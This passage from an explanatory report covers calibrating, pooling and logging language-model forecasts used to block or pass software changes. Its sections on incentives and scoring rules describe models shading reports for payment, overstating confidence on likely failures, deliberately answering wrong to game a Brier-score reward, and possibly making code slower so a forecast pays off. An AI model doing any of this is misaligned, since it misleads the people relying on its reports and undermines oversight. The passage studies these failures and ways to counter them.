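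| Item | Entry in this case |
|---|---|
| Target event | Highest one-minute average response time above 200 ms within 24 hours of release |
| Raw reports | "Likely"; 0.90 on "yes"; 150 to 230 ms at the 90% level |
| Source of each report | Model version, full prompt, settings, time and evidence supplied |
| Calibrators | Beta(7, 3) with 26 of 40; temperature 2; 60% coverage; normal distribution |
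| Calibrated probabilities | 0.66, 0.75 and 0.42 |
| Pooling | Base rate 0.5 in the records and now; summed log-odds; discount 0.65 |
| Costs | 7 for blocking a good change, 3 for passing a bad one, 1 for a review |
| Decision | Sent to an engineer, with the reason |
| Review | Who reviewed it, what they saw, their verdict and any change they made |
| Outcome | Measured peak, or the load-test result if the team blocked the change |

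Each calibrator also needs an identifier for the data used to fit it. If the log contains only "temperature 2", nobody can tell whether the team fitted it before or after a model update. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends dataset and run identifiers for this kind of tracing.

Some organisations will need such logs by law. The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out the EU AI Act's rule that high-risk AI systems must allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. An annotated copy gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for one group of these systems and 2 August 2028 for the other. A tool that checks software changes might not count as high-risk, but its owner would still need the logs to correct mistakes.

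*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In this case, a log that recorded only "approved by engineer" would not show whether the engineer ran a load test or just accepted the pooled probability.

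### Models that shade their reports

All these calculations assume that the models will report as they did in the past. But if a model's reward depends on what people do with its reports, it might learn to report something other than its best estimate.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested this in a two-round simulated game. The model earned a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it, whether or not it succeeded, but failures could damage its reputation. The researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, so it had nothing to estimate. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

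They also tested the model on real maths questions, where it had to judge its own chances. The game doubled the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, from 0.096 to 0.192. When it reported a confidence of at least 0.90 in the game, it was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 86.8% when the researchers asked for its confidence outside the game.

A calibrator fitted on reports from the game could lower the 0.90, but it couldn't restore the information the model had left out. Outside the game, average confidence was 0.285 higher in right answers than in wrong ones, but inside it the gap was only 0.139. Arghal and colleagues estimate that 71% of the user's loss came from missing information, which the user couldn't recover even by knowing exactly how the model shaded its reports.

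Models can also shade estimates of quantities. In *Read, Then Shade?*, Hasani Balyani (2026) had four small vision-language models report a red circle's position on a scale to a client. The prompt promised a simulated payment for a report 3 units to one side of the true position. Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave the paid answer in all 120 cases when the prompt also stated the true position in words, and in 87 when the model had to read it from an image. The effect varied widely between models, and Gemma 3 4B gave the paid answer in only 19 cases with the position in words and 6 with the image. Three of the four models shaded every report when they had the position in words, even when told that the client wanted the true value.

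Incentives that reward accuracy can also make reports more informative. In a pilot described in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional coins on their answers. About 99% of answers with bets of at least 40,000 coins were right, while answers with small bets were much less reliable.

The software team could test for shading by asking each model the same question with and without any mention of what depends on the answer. This would reveal shading caused by the prompt, but not shading that the model learned in training and applies regardless of the prompt.

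### What proper scoring rules can do

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper because if a model assigns probability p to a slowdown but reports r, its expected penalty is (r − p)² higher than if it had reported p.

This also shows how weakly the Brier score discourages small misreports. Suppose Model B's report alone determines whether the team blocks a change, and its reward is the negative of its Brier score plus a bonus of 0.01 for each blocked change. If its actual estimate is 0.65, reporting 0.70 worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.05² = 0.0025 and earns the bonus. A scoring rule that is proper on its own therefore stops being proper when the forecaster also gains from the decision.

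*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from a park to a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier shows that if the mayor knows how large the forecaster's interest in the decision is, payments that offset it can restore honest reporting. If the mayor knows this only roughly, the forecaster may still exaggerate, but the mayor can limit by how much.

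The team can also move the threshold. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that a suitable threshold leads to the same decisions as seeing the forecasters' beliefs would. With a bonus of 0.01, Model B will exaggerate by at most 0.1, because 0.1² = 0.01. If the team blocks changes only when Model B reports at least 0.80, Model B will report that much exactly when its belief is at least 0.70.

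But every belief from 0.70 to 0.80 is then reported as 0.80. That is enough for a single yes-or-no decision, but it removes information the team needs if it pools Model B's report with others.

The team also needs outcomes to score the reports, but if it blocks a change, it never sees how the change would have performed in use. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) considers a scheme that applies a proper score to checked reports and gives unchecked ones credit according to what they claimed. The paper proves that this scheme encourages honesty only if it checks every report. The team could instead load-test a random sample of changes, chosen without regard to the reports, and give every unchecked report the same fixed reward.

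A model can report its confidence honestly without having done careful work. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a proper rule may not reward a forecaster enough to justify the effort of research. For example, if a model starts at 0.5 and a load test would reveal the answer, running the test improves its expected Brier score by 0.25. If its training penalises the test's computing time by more than that, the model will do better by skipping the test and reporting 0.5. The paper also notes that a rule that is proper for someone who cares only about the average payment may not be proper for someone who dislikes risk.

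### Scoring rules in training

In training, a proper score can reward wrong answers. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to state its confidence with each answer. When the reward was only the Brier score or the logarithmic score, accuracy fell almost to zero. A model can earn a nearly perfect score by giving a clearly wrong answer and stating a confidence near 0.

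Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer prevents this if the Brier penalty is small enough. If the penalty has weight k and the model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is

p − kp(1 − p)

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The honest reward is always positive with k = 1, but with k = 2 it is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model earns more on hard questions by answering wrong on purpose and reporting a confidence of 0.

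The experiments mostly matched this prediction. On the hardest part of a reading task, accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone, 20.3% with k = 1 and 9.6% with k = 2. On the easiest part, k = 2 lowered accuracy only from 62.7% to 53.0%. An overall accuracy figure could therefore obscure much of the loss of accuracy on hard questions.

Asking for the probability of the target event avoids this trick, because the model can't control whether the peak passes 200 ms. But if the same model also writes the software, it could improve its score by making the change so slow that a forecast of 0.99 is safe.

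A team can also choose a score that suits its decision. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a Brier-type reward by averaging the rewards for decisions at every threshold from 0 to 1, all weighted equally. Giving more weight to thresholds around 0.7 would penalise mistakes more where they could change this team's decision. The score remains proper as long as every threshold keeps some weight, but it wouldn't protect against a model that gains from having changes blocked.
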